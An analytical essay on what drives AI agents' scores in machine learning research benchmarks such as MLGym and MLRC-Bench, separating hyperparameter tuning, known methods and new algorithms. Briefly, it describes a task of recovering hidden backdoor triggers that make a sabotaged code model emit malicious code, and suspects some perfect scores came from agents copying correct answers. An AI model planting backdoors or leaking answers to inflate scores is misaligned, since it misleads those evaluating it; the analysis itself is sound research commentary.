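# Hyperparameter tuning, ensembling and new algorithms in AI agents' machine learning competition results

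## What agents do in machine learning competitions and where a gain can come from

In a machine learning competition, the organisers publish a prediction problem, such as naming the object in a photograph, along with example data and a metric, the formula that turns predictions into a score. Entrants write programs that learn from the examples, and the organisers rank the entrants on data that none of them has seen. Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests, has run thousands, and the big machine learning conferences hold their own. In the last few years, researchers have begun to enter AI agents as well. An agent here is a language model that writes and runs code in a loop, with tools and a budget, to improve a score. The software around the model, which sets its tools, prompts and search procedure, is called its scaffold.

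Agents now often improve on the solution they start from, but the score alone does not show how. An agent that tried forty values of one hyperparameter can get the same score as an agent that worked out a better way of training, yet the two results have very different implications for whether AI systems can do research. The difference matters partly because, according to *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), agents that could improve their own training code might advance the strongest AI models much faster than human researchers do.

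### How a run goes

*MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses a fairly typical version of the loop. The agent receives a task description, a folder of data, and starter code that trains a working but weak solution, the baseline. At each step the language model writes a short passage of reasoning and one command. The computer runs the command and returns the output, which the model reads before writing the next command. Commands can open or edit files or launch training runs. The agent can score its current solution as often as it likes with a "validate" command, and a "submit" command ends the session. If the agent hasn't submitted after 50 steps, the software submits the code as it stands. The full log of reasoning, code versions, experiments and scores is the run's trajectory.

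Several details of this set-up affect where a gain can come from. Nathani and colleagues limited the time for each training command (30 minutes on the image-classification tasks) so that an agent could not raise its score just by training a larger model. The model sees only its five most recent steps, so it can lose track of a good configuration it found early on. The software includes a tool for searching the research literature, but the experiments ran without it, so any published technique the agents used came from the language model's own training or from the starter code.

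A reported gain also depends on which data the agent is scored on during a run. Good practice is to choose among solutions using a validation set and to keep the test set hidden until the final score. In MLGym, however, the "validate" command returns the score on the test set. An agent that tries thirty configurations and keeps the top one is then selecting partly for quality and partly for luck on those particular examples, and the reported gain includes that luck. Tuning is especially prone to this problem because it consists of trying many near-identical variants.

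### Four changes to an image classifier

One MLGym task uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The task's baseline labels 49.71% of the test photographs correctly. The run below is invented, but it includes only the kinds of changes that agents can make on such a task.

The agent starts with the learning rate, which controls how far training shifts a network's weights at each update. It changes the rate in the script from 0.1 to 0.01, sees the validation score rise, and then doubles the number of passes through the data. This is hyperparameter tuning, which means changing settings while keeping the method the same, including the network, the update rule and the measure of error. Search programs without language models have done this for years under the name hyperparameter optimization (HPO).

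Next the agent replaces the small network with a ResNet, a deep network design from 2015, using weights that other people have already trained on more than a million labelled photographs. It swaps the last layer for one with ten outputs and trains the whole network a little further on CIFAR-10. A network reused in this way as the body of a solution is called a backbone. On a task like this one, changing the backbone would probably bring the biggest improvement of the run. The agent has adopted a known method, meaning a published architecture, loss or training technique that it uses essentially unchanged. Choosing the right one takes knowledge, and a person who did it well would get credit as an engineer, but the idea came from the literature.

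The agent then trains the same network five times from different random starting points and averages the five sets of predicted probabilities. The networks make partly different mistakes (three might favour "cat" for a blurred photograph and two "dog"), so the average makes fewer mistakes than a typical one of the five. Combining the predictions of several trained models is called ensembling. It is a published technique and could be counted as a known method. It has its own category here because it can be added to almost any solution, and because it raises the score by using more computing time (five times as much in this example) without changing what any single model learns.

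Last, the agent rewrites the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The agent's five networks give different predictions for some of the training photographs. The agent treats this as a sign that the labels on those photographs may be unreliable, so it changes the loss to −*w* log *p* and gives those photographs a low weight *w*.

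This loss counts as a new algorithm if it is unpublished or substantially changes a published method, and if it produces part of the gain itself. The code alone doesn't show whether either condition holds. Researchers have proposed many schemes for giving doubtful examples less weight, so someone has to check whether the agent's formula matches one of them. Someone also has to train the same network again with *w* equal to 1 everywhere and everything else held fixed. If the accuracy is the same, the new loss contributed nothing. Agents often make several edits between one score and the next, so it is easy to credit a new loss with a gain that came from a longer training schedule introduced at the same time.

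### Three benchmarks

MLGym, by Nathani and colleagues, has 13 tasks. They are CIFAR-10, a second image-classification set, image captioning, house prices, judging whether one sentence follows from another, training a small language model, three reinforcement learning environments (where a program learns by trial and reward), three repeated two-player games, and a logic-solving task in which the agent writes the rule that picks the next variable to try. Most baselines are simple, such as a linear model for house prices and random choice for the logic task. In the games, the agent may read its opponent's code. The main score, AUP, is based on the ratio between the best agent's result and a given agent's result on each task, arranged so that 1 is the best possible. It is the area under a curve that shows, for every distance from the best, the share of tasks on which the agent comes that close.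 An agent that fails to beat the baseline on a task gets a ratio 5% worse than the baseline's. Nathani and colleagues run each model four times per task and compute AUP twice, once from the best final submission and once from the best attempt at any point. Later users, as in *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), also report whether the agent beats the baseline. A gain from a better learning rate counts the same as an equal gain from a new algorithm in both forms of scoring.

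**MLRC-Bench.** Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-BENCH*, went looking for problems on which tuning would not be enough. They screened competitions from recent conferences and left out those that an exhaustive search over settings, a standard algorithm applied to a new dataset, or clever prompting of a language model could solve. Seven remained:

- merging several language models into one
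- recovering hidden trigger phrases that make a sabotaged code-writing model produce malicious code
- finding and labelling actions in video
- forecasting rainfall from satellite images
- making a model "unlearn" part of its training data
- recommending the next product to a shopper
- learning new image classes from a handful of examples

The agent gets starter code with a baseline and may edit only the folder that holds the method. It works against a development set, usually for up to 50 steps and five hours. The software saves a copy of the code after every change, picks the copy with the best development score, and runs that one on a hidden test set, so the weakness in MLGym's "validate" command does not arise. Zhang and colleagues convert each result to a common scale:

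score = 100 × (agent − baseline) / (top human − baseline)

The baseline scores 0, the best human entry scores 100, and an agent that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score. If the baseline reaches 40% accuracy and the best human team 80%, an agent at 44% scores 10. The reported score is the best of eight trials, which will overstate the typical performance of an agent whose results vary a lot.

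MLE-bench consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions, which Chan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, chose after screening 586 by hand. The competitions cover areas that include text, images and signal processing. The agent gets a description, the data and 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor, but no starter solution, and must produce a file of predictions. It can check the file's format on a local server but gets no score, so it has to set aside validation data if it wants to compare models. Chan and colleagues place each submission on the competition's original human leaderboard and award medals by Kaggle's own thresholds. In a contest with more than a thousand teams, bronze means the top 10% and silver the top 5%. The main measure is the share of attempts that win any medal. The rules forbid an agent to write predictions from its own knowledge or look up solutions online, and code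 more than 60% similar to one of the competition's leading public notebooks leads to disqualification.

Because MLE-bench has no baseline, a gain can be measured from the agent's first working solution, from the median human, or from the same agent with some part switched off. Each choice gives a gain of a different size to divide among its sources. Chan and colleagues also note that agents often have newer tools than the original entrants had. An agent can therefore win a medal in a 2018 competition by using a method published in 2022, without any new idea of its own.

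### Where a known method ends

Tuning is fairly easy to distinguish from other changes, though there is some disagreement over whether adding layers to a network is tuning or a redesign. New algorithms are much harder to distinguish from known methods.

Suppose that in the last step of the invented run the agent had used focal loss, −(1 − *p*)^γ log *p*. The extra factor shrinks the loss on examples that the network already gets right with confidence. Researchers published it in 2017 for detecting objects in images, where there is far more empty background than objects. Now suppose an agent applies the same formula to rainfall forecasting, where dry pixels far outnumber wet ones, and nobody has published that combination. This could be called a known method, because the agent copied a published formula. It could also be called a discovery, because somebody had to see that dry pixels pose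 the same problem as background, and conferences accept papers whose only contribution is a transfer like this.

I don't think either view is silly,

 and published work on agents leaves room for both. Nathani and colleagues treat the transfer of methods between fields as one aspect of novelty among several, and they suggest testing it automatically, for instance by trying a new network design on DNA, molecules and music. They also doubt that anyone can yet define scientific novelty formally enough for an agent to work with.

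The same problem comes up in real submissions, where the cases are less clear-cut. On the model-merging task in MLRC-Bench, one agent combined the models by taking the median of each weight, where the baseline took the mean. The median is centuries old, and using it here is at most a small step. On the unlearning task, another agent proposed a "Gradient Ascent Unlearning Algorithm", which first trains in reverse on the data to be forgotten, to increase the model's error on them, and then trains normally on the rest. Researchers had already published unlearning by gradient ascent. For the rainfall task, Zhang and colleagues mention that variants of U-Net, a well-known network design for image segmentation, are easy to find online. An agent may produce another variant, but there is no agreed number of altered layers that makes a variant a new architecture.

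Rediscovery is also hard to judge. Nathani and colleagues rank agents' research abilities on six levels, and at Level 2 an agent matches the best published result with access only to papers that came before it. A human who did this would have had the idea independently, but it is hard to be sure of that with a language model because its training data may include the paper that reported the result.

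Here, a method counts as known if anyone had published it before the run, for any field, even if the agent seems to have arrived at it alone. Focal loss is therefore a known method when an agent uses it for rainfall forecasting. If the agent has to rework the formula to fit the task, and the reworked part produces some of the gain, the result counts as new. This definition gives no credit for spotting that a method would transfer well, but a second person can check the classification against the literature, which is harder to do with a judgement about insight.

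The studies themselves do not share this line, so a "novel" solution in one of them may be an ordinary one in another:

- Nathani and colleagues reserve their Level 3, "Novel Scientific Contribution", for work of the standard of a top conference, such as a new method that sets the best result on several benchmarks. MLGym aims at Level 1, improving a baseline that is not the state of the art.
- Zhang and colleagues built the need for new methods into their choice of tasks, and separately had a language model, OpenAI's o1, rate each solution's innovativeness from 1 to 5.
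- Chan and colleagues did not try to score novelty. Their similarity check catches copied code, and they concede that the reuse of somebody's high-level strategy is difficult to detect.

Researchers have four main ways of working out how a gain divides among the sources:

- Reading runs: a person goes through trajectories and notes what the agent changed before each rise in score.
- Inspecting code: a person compares the submitted program with the baseline and with published methods.
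- Counting techniques: a program or a language model searches many logs or solutions for named techniques and tallies how often each appears.
- Ablation: the researchers remove or forbid one component, run the agent or its solution again and measure how far the score falls, although the separate falls need not add up to the whole gain.

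## What the MLGym authors concluded from their agents' runs

In February 2025 Nathani and colleagues concluded that the leading language models of the time could improve on MLGym's baselines, "usually by finding better hyperparameters", but did not come up with new hypotheses, algorithms or architectures. The paper contains little that would let a reader check this conclusion.

The experiments covered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. All five came out in 2024, and their makers have since replaced them several times, so the conclusion may not hold for later models.

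Every model used the same scaffold, an adapted version of SWE-agent, which other researchers had written to fix software bugs. Agents had 50 steps, and each training command could run for 30 minutes, or 40 for image captioning, sentence pairs and language modelling. Runs used at most two graphics processors and took about four hours on CIFAR-10, two hours on the reinforcement learning tasks and half an hour on the games. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1-preview reached the spending cap often enough that a higher cap might have raised their scores. The goal stated in the prompt is the best possible score, and the prompt includes the suggestion of "comparing different algorithms" but no request for anything new.

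### The scores

On every task at least one model beat the baseline. The figures below are the best final submission from four runs.

| Task | Measure | Baseline | Best agent | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | accuracy | 0.497 | 0.894 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing photographs) | accuracy | 0.783 | 0.945 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Image captioning | BLEU | 0.279 | 0.294 | Llama 3.1 405B |
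| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | accuracy | 0.525 | 0.838 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| House prices | R² | 0.880 | 0.931 | o1-preview |
| Language modelling | loss (lower is better) | 4.673 | 3.966 | o1-preview |
| Breakout | average score | 48.8 | 71.4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Mountain Car | average reward | 33.8 | 96.3 | o1-preview |
| Meta Maze | average return | 15.7 | 48.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 3-SAT (logic solving) | seconds (lower is better) | 16.2 | 13.7 | GPT-4o |
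| Battle of the Sexes | average reward | 1.023 | 1.443 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | average reward | 2.372 | 2.630 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Colonel Blotto | average reward | −0.248 | 0.247 | o1-preview |

Individual models did much worse than the table suggests. Llama 3.1 405B never produced a working language model, GPT-4o never produced a valid Breakout player, and GPT-4o's final score on Mountain Car was −216.6, far below the starter code. Four of the five models finished below the baseline on captioning, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reached 0.298 during a run but submitted a solution that scored 0.125. For final submissions, o1-preview had the highest score on the overall measure, AUP, with 1.176, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.135), Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.125), Llama 3.1 405B (1.039) and GPT-4o (1.029).

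The abstract also says the agents did not make "substantial improvements". This is hard to reconcile with a rise from 50% to 89% on CIFAR-10, unless "substantial" means relative to the best published results, but the paper doesn't specify the comparison.

### What stands behind "usually"

The claim about hyperparameters appears only in the abstract. The closest thing to evidence for it is two sets of counts from an analysis of 220 trajectories (11 of the 13 tasks, five models, four runs each).

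In MLGym, about 75% of the errors that ended a run were evaluation errors, typically a missing or badly formatted submission file. Half of all agent actions edited files and only 1% searched through them, and agents ran scripts and checked their scores at a steady rate throughout their runs. This is consistent with agents repeatedly making a change, training and checking the score. But the software sorted actions by the command used, so lowering the learning rate and adding an original loss function both count as "Edit". The counts therefore cannot separate tuning from other kinds of work.

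The paper does not report sorting solutions by type or running an ablation. It does not define what counts as a hyperparameter change or describe anyone reading the logs to answer this question. The claim is presumably the researchers' own impression from the runs. It deserves some weight, since they built the tasks and had all the logs, but "usually" could mean 60% of the gains or 95%. They did not measure the share that tuning alone can deliver, though a later experiment restricted an agent to tuning.

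The paper's appendix also contains clear examples of tuning, in which an agent saves its best training configuration to a memory tool, retrieves it later and continues to vary it. However, the runs behind the table above did not have the memory tool, so these examples come from a different set-up.

Some of the models also wrote very little. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged about 1,600 output tokens (word fragments) and GPT-4o about 2,400, compared with 12,400 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 60,700 for o1-preview. If these are totals per run, as they seem to be, Gemini 1.5 Pro produced only a couple of pages of reasoning and code in a whole run. That is enough to change some settings or load a published network from a library, but it leaves very little room for a new design.

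On the MLGym project page, Nathani, Madaan and colleagues write that agents can improve on a task by "generating new ideas and hypotheses", among other steps. This differs from the abstract, but the page advertises the software and probably describes what an agent is free to do, so the abstract is the better guide to what the agents did.

### What the tasks allowed an agent to change

The paper does not print the winning solutions. For some tasks, though, the starter code and the rules narrow down what can have changed.

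The starter code for MNLI further trains BERT, a language model Google published in 2018, on the task's sentence pairs. The task description asks the agent for "good hyper-parameters and fine-tuning strategy". The baseline scores 52.5%, and the three best agents scored between 83% and 84%. Google's researchers had reported about 85% with the smaller version of BERT in 2018, so the agents brought a badly configured version of a known method roughly up to its ordinary result. Better settings would be enough to do that. Of all the tasks, this one fits the abstract's description best.

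The baseline for CIFAR-10 image classification trains for about 15 minutes and the limit is 30, so an agent could double the training time without any other change. The same holds for language modelling, where the baseline takes 20 of the 40 minutes allowed. But doubling the training time would be unlikely to lift CIFAR-10 accuracy from 50% to 89%. A better network is a more plausible source of much of that gain, and good ones are readily available, such as the original ResNets, which passed 93%. The abstract rules out new architectures but has no separate category for existing ones, so some of the gains it attributes to hyperparameters may have come from switching to a known architecture.

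**Logic solving and the games.** These four tasks involve no training, so there is no learning rate to adjust. In 3-SAT, a program has to find true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a long list of three-part conditions. The solver tries a value and backtracks when it fails. The agent can edit only the rule for picking the next variable. The best agent cut the time for 100 problems by about 15%. Textbooks describe several good rules, such as picking the variable that occurs most often in the shortest remaining conditions, so an agent can implement a known rule without inventing a new one.

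In the games, the agent writes a strategy against a fixed opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the opponent mixes cooperation, defection and reactions to the previous round over 20 rounds. The agent can read the opponent's code, so its task is to work out a good reply. All five models scored between 2.56 and 2.63, which suggests they found similar replies. "Finding better hyperparameters" describes this work poorly, and the abstract's "usually" makes most sense if it refers to the nine tasks that involve training.

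### The level the tasks were built for

The six-level scale by Nathani and colleagues runs from reproducing a published paper (Level 0) to months or years of research that might deserve a Nobel or Turing prize (Level 5). MLGym's tasks are at Level 1, and Level 3 is the first that requires a new method.

An agent did not need a new algorithm to do well, because published techniques comfortably beat the simple baselines, such as the two-layer network for clothing photographs. With 50 steps and no access to the literature, an agent that pursued an original idea would probably have scored lower than one that tried known techniques. The abstract lists "generating new ideas and hypotheses" among the skills that the tasks require. But by the researchers' own account the agents beat the baselines without new hypotheses, so beating a baseline, at least, did not require them.

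This limits what the finding shows about ability. The agents produced nothing new, but they were rewarded for other things, and a human engineer under the same rules might well have done the same. Still, Nathani and colleagues consider language modelling, the games and 3-SAT open problems where new solutions are possible, and they report that no agent found one there either. Zhang and colleagues object that problems such as CIFAR-10 do not represent current research directions, which was one of their reasons for building their own benchmark.

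### Later scores on the same tasks

In 2026, *ML-AutoResearch* used MLGym again, with newer and much smaller models. Its researchers, at Princeton, Arizona State and Microsoft, fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 17,000 logs of GPT-5 working on automatically generated tasks. The filter that worked best kept a log only if the run had beaten its baseline, regardless of the method used.

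Average AUP over three evaluation runs rose from 0.911 to 0.963 for the smallest model, from 0.892 to 0.973 for the middle one and from 0.929 to 0.984 for the largest. These scores can't be compared with o1-preview's 1.176, because AUP depends on which agents are in the comparison. AUP also varies widely between evaluations of the same model. In a companion experiment, an untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 1.58, 0.63 and 0.85 in three evaluations, a spread much larger than the 3% average gain from training in that experiment.

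Much of the improvement came from submitting something that worked. Before the extra training, the 8-billion-parameter model had no valid result in three attempts on CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST, MNLI or Breakout. Afterwards it had at least two valid results on each, although its average on Breakout, 30.0, was still well below the 48.8 that the starter code scored in 2025. An agent can gain a lot of AUP by producing code that runs and a file in the right format, without better settings or methods.

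A few of the new scores are implausibly high. On CIFAR-10, the trained 14-billion-parameter model averages 0.667 over three runs, with one invalid run counted as zero. Both valid runs must therefore have scored 100%, which no published classifier achieves on this test set. On captioning, the same model averages 0.760 with a standard deviation of 0.416. The metric, BLEU, measures overlap with human-written captions and cannot exceed 1. With that average and spread, two of the three scores must be almost 1.0 and the third about 0.28, the baseline's level. A score of 1.0 means the agent's captions matched the human ones almost word for word.

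The most likely explanation is that the correct answers got into the submissions, either because the agent copied them or because of an error in its code. When discussing these results, *ML-AutoResearch* covers more reliable execution and two cases where scores fell, but not the perfect scores. If the answers did leak, part of the measured gain did not come from tuning, known methods or new algorithms, and the leak also inflates the average AUP.

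Another odd result came from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the smallest model averaged 3.39 after training while the two larger trained models stayed at about 2.64, close to the scores of the best agents of 2025. The smallest model may have found a much stronger reply to the opponent, possibly even an original one, but the score alone can't show this and the paper does not analyse the strategy.

Like the 2025 paper, *ML-AutoResearch* examines scores, types of action and types of error. It reports that the untrained models mostly got stuck repeating edits that had no effect, while the trained ones escaped these loops and more often failed on the submission format. GPT-4o and GPT-5, the larger commercial models used for comparison, also avoided the loops but often ended below the baseline. These analyses do not sort the successful changes into tuning, known methods and new algorithms. The researchers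 say their training teaches agents to run and refine experiments but does not explicitly optimise for scientific novelty.

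## What agents submitted to research competitions that were chosen to need new methods

MLGym rewards an agent for using published techniques well, so it can't show whether an agent would come up with something new if it had to. Zhang and colleagues tried to test this in MLRC-Bench by choosing only competitions that called for "genuine methodological innovation". They left out any that could be won by exhaustive tuning or a standard algorithm such as XGBoost, which many Kaggle entrants try first. They also required the organisers to have published starter code, data splits and an evaluation procedure, and dropped competitions that newer general-purpose models had more or less solved.

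Zhang and colleagues screened the contests by judging each one in advance. They don't report running a hyperparameter search on the seven tasks to confirm that it fails, so we can't tell from MLRC-Bench how far tuning alone would get. Their protection against memorised answers is also partial. Winning teams usually publish a report but not always their code, so a language model is less likely to have seen the winning program in training. But tutorials and public code repositories are full of the general methods behind such programs.

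### Seven scores and one average

The benchmark's common scale sets the baseline at 0 and the best human entry at 100. Zhang and colleagues tested five models released between July 2024 and January 2025, all in MLAB, a general-purpose scaffold in which the model alternates between writing reflections and taking actions such as editing a file or running a script. The table gives the best of eight trials. The last column shows how far the top human entry beat the baseline on the competition's own metric, and the bottom row shows the average recalculated from the other six tasks.

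| Task | gemini-exp-1206 | Llama 3.1 405B | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Top human over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 43.1 | 31.5 | 25.1 | 14.6 | 47.5 | +212% |
| Backdoor triggers | 12.9 | 11.5 | 6.2 | 39.9 | 10.4 | +621% |
| Unlearning | 5.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 | −94.7 | −18.0 | +62% |
| Model merging | 5.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | +68% |
| Product recommendation | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.6 | +413% |
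| Actions in video | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | +285% |
| New image classes | −1.1 | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 | +305% |
| Average | 9.3 | 6.3 | 4.2 | −5.2 | 5.4 | |
| Average without rainfall | 3.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 | −8.5 | −1.6 | |

The main result is a mean score of 9.3 for gemini-exp-1206, an experimental Google model from December 2024. Its scores on the seven tasks total 65.1 points, and about two thirds of that (43.1) comes from the rainfall task. The mean falls to 3.7 without rainfall, and to 1.8 without the backdoor task as well. GPT-4o's result depends on rainfall even more. On the other six tasks combined, it scored lower than submitting the starter code unchanged would have.

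The ranking of the models is also fragile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes last because of its unlearning score, and without that task it would average 9.7 against 9.9 for gemini-exp-1206. The unlearning score is so low partly because the top human beat that task's baseline by only 62%, so a method that lost 58.6% of the baseline's score gets −94.7. The same proportional loss on the backdoor task would lower the score by about 9 points. Averaging the percentage improvements over the baseline instead puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, with 31.9% against 25.0%, because of the backdoor task.

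### Rainfall and backdoor triggers

The rainfall program receives an hour of satellite images in 11 bands of visible and infrared light. It must produce 32 rain maps for the hours ahead, with pixels about 2 km wide, compared with about 12 km in the satellite images. U-Net suits this task well because the inputs and outputs are both images. GPT-4o's solution doubled the baseline's score on the competition metric, and the best human entry roughly tripled the baseline's score.

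Zhang and colleagues say GPT-4o's result is likely due to the U-Net variants available online, but they don't test this. They could have put the baseline's network back into GPT-4o's program, kept everything else the same and measured the difference. They also don't print the program, so readers can't rule out that some of the gain came from longer training or a better learning rate. Agents had 100 steps and ten hours on this task, twice the usual allowance, because the baseline takes a long time to train.

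If the U-Net explanation is right, most of the rainfall gain came from a known method, and the screening for contests that need new methods worked less well for this contest than for the others. The benchmark's largest gains would then have come from the task that least needed a new method. The known method still didn't solve the task, since it got the agent not quite halfway to the best human entry.

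The backdoor task has a different weakness, a poor baseline. Entrants are given a piece of malicious code and must recover the secret phrase, at most ten tokens long, that makes the sabotaged model write it. The baseline uses GCG, a 2023 method that starts from an arbitrary phrase and repeatedly swaps single tokens, guided by the model's gradients, until the phrase produces the wanted output. According to Zhang and colleagues, GCG does little better than guessing on this task, so almost any sensible search would beat it, and every competing model did.

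Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result of 39.9 is still some way ahead of the others. Its solution scored about three and a half times the baseline but was slow and complicated. Without the code, nobody can tell whether it used an original search procedure or ran an ordinary one for longer.

### Two programs that lost to the baseline

Zhang and colleagues print the code of two solutions, both failures they chose as case studies. These may not resemble the solutions that produced the gains.

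The first is the median merge mentioned earlier, which the o3-mini agent wrote for a task that required combining two language models. It scored 0.7% below the baseline's mean. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a median varies more than a mean, especially when there are few models.

That explanation has a problem, because the median of two numbers is their mean. If the two models have 0.2 and −0.4 for some weight, both methods should give −0.1, and the merged model should match the baseline exactly. But the agent's program uses the median function in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, which returns the lower of the two middle values when given an even number of them. In this example it returns −0.4. So if the program did receive two models, it kept the lower value of every weight, though a comment in the code describes the result as robust. The damage was small, presumably because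 the two models' weights were already close.

The second program is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's "Gradient Ascent Unlearning Algorithm". Entrants get a model that estimates people's age group from photographs of their faces, and must make it behave as if it had never seen some of those photographs. The program trains the model in reverse for two passes over the photographs to be forgotten, at a learning rate of 0.0001, and normally for five passes over the rest, at 0.01. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the method fails because it separates forgetting from retaining, when each update should balance the two.

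This is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues' grading of the runs suggests another cause. On their eight-level scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best level on this task is the one for agents that beat the baseline during development but fell below it on the hidden test. Agents develop their unlearning method on CIFAR-10, and the test uses faces, so a two-phase method seems to have worked on one dataset and failed on another. Separating the phases is unlikely to be the whole reason. The code fixes the learning rates and the number of passes, and values that suit small photographs of objects may badly damage a model trained on faces. Zhang and colleagues don't report running the same program on the faces with other settings, or testing a version that trains on both goals at once, either of which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

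Both programs use known methods in the sense defined earlier. The loss in the merging case probably comes from how a library function behaves, and the loss in the unlearning case may come from poor settings, so neither is much evidence of whether the underlying idea was good.

### The tasks where almost nothing moved

On the remaining three tasks, the best result of any model was 3.0, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on product recommendation. Entrants in that task use the items a shopper has viewed to predict a ranked list of 100 products the shopper might look at next. The agent's solution beat the baseline by about 12%, while the top human entry beat the baseline by 413%.

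No model beat the baseline at learning new image classes from a few examples, and four of the five scored exactly −4.9. Independent attempts at a new method are unlikely to get identical scores, so these agents may have submitted the same program, perhaps one that came with the starter code. Time may also have been an obstacle, because a method can run for up to 3.5 hours on this task and a session lasts five hours. An agent that used the full 3.5 hours could try only one version.

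### Longer programs, similar scores

Within each run, Zhang and colleagues also compared every new version of the solution with the baseline on development score, running time and lines of code (excluding comments and blank lines). Running time and code length kept rising. GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores improved gradually, while the other three models' scores levelled off after a few versions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents over-refine their solutions, making them longer and slower for little benefit.

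This may happen because an agent adds a component, sees a similar score and adds another without removing the first. The curves don't prove that the added code was useless, though, because nobody removed parts of the finished programs and ran them again. The curves also don't show that the improvements came from better methods. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that longer running time may be confounded with solution quality, so part of the two improving models' gains could come from more computation.

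Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o label every step of gemini-exp-1206's trajectories with one of seven stages, leaving out rainfall because of its longer runs. The agent spent many steps reading files and very few analysing the problem or generating ideas. It went quickly to writing code, then to debugging, and often submitted without trying variants. GPT-4o-mini judged that the agent fixed only 17.2% of the errors it ran into. About 11.5% of its steps failed because it gave a tool the wrong arguments. Rushing to submit seems hard to reconcile with over-refining, but the curves cover all five models and the stage labels only one, which may explain some of the difference.

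A developer rebuilt Zhang and colleagues' MLRC-Bench for Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's public library of AI tests, and found that GPT-4o and o3-mini typically submitted straight after implementing their first approach. If agents in the original runs did the same, most of them were not tuning much. Nathani and colleagues credited tuning with most of the gains on MLGym, but the agents on MLRC-Bench may have produced neither new algorithms nor properly tuned old ones. In that case, their low scores are weak evidence that tuning would have failed.

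According to the developer's notes, the original software used a helper model, OpenAI's o1-mini, to edit scripts. The model under test described each change, and o1-mini wrote the code. Some of the failures in the table may therefore be due to o1-mini rather than the model under test.

### When people supplied the idea

An agent can fail because it has no good idea or because it can't turn a good idea into working code. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two by giving GPT-4o ideas. In one version, the ideas came from leading papers and top competitors' reports. In another, they came from Chain-of-Ideas, an agent that arranges research papers into a sequence and proposes the next step. It ran on OpenAI's o1. The scaffold and the number of trials stayed the same.

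| Task | GPT-4o alone | With human ideas | With AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 47.5 | 12.3 | 39.4 |
| Backdoor triggers | 10.4 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Unlearning | −18.0 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Model merging | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Product recommendation | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Actions in video | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| New image classes | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| Average | 5.4 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Average without rainfall | −1.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

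On average GPT-4o did worse with the human ideas than without them, but the order reverses if the rainfall competition is left out. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the fall from 47.5 to 12.3. The human idea may have led GPT-4o to try something harder than a standard network it could build reliably, or the 47.5 may have come from one lucky trial.

They also measured how often the ideas led to a success, defined as closing at least 5% of the gap to the top human. They used pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds. If each trial succeeds independently with probability *q*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*, so an agent that succeeds once in ten tries has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight. By this measure, supplying ideas helped, and human ideas helped more than AI ideas.

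The two results are compatible because pass@k doesn't measure the size of a success. GPT-4o's rainfall score passes the 5% mark with or without the human idea, so losing 35 points doesn't change its pass@k on that task. Its unlearning score rises from well below the baseline to just above the mark, which adds a success. The success rate is probably a better guide than the average to whether ideas help an agent, because one task cannot dominate it.

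Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o eight trials and found no significant difference in performance between trying four AI ideas twice each, two ideas four times each, and one idea eight times. They think extra trials help little once the agent has a good idea.

The human ideas supplied to GPT-4o are known methods as defined here, so the experiment measures how much it gained from a written description of a good known method. Its scores improved somewhat on unlearning and slightly on product recommendation. But even with ideas from the best entries and papers available, its highest score on any task was 12.3, and on merging it fell below the baseline. The scores should have risen much further if a lack of ideas had been the main obstacle, so implementation was evidently a large obstacle too, at least for this model.

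The test may have been harder than it looks. A winning idea may need weeks of adjustment by people who know the data, or more computing time than the half hour per run that most MLRC-Bench tasks allow. In either case, no agent could reproduce the winner's result in five hours, however well it wrote code. Presumably o1-mini also wrote the edits here, so the experiment tests a pair of models. I'd still expect a strong engineer with the same ideas to score well above 12.3 in at least one case, but nobody has run that comparison.

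When o1 rated the solutions for innovativeness, its ratings had almost no correlation with how well the solutions performed (−0.06).

### Repeats and newer entries

Zhang and colleagues report the best test result out of eight trials, which brings back some of the selection by luck that the hidden test set was meant to prevent. This matters most for tasks where one lucky trial can lift a score from zero.

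The Inspect Evals rebuild casts some doubt on the smaller gains. The developer's best GPT-4o results were −0.3 on backdoor triggers, compared with 10.4 originally, and −3.4 on unlearning, compared with −18.0. On merging, both versions gave 2.0. The developer could not test rainfall because the data were unavailable, so the task that contributed most to the original averages has no independent repeat. The rebuild's scores often reflected only the baseline, because this version grades whichever method the agent ran last. The developer thinks it plausible that some of the original best-of-eight successes were due to chance. The rebuild is one person's attempt, with a different helper model and no saved versions of the code to choose from, so it doesn't refute the smaller gains.

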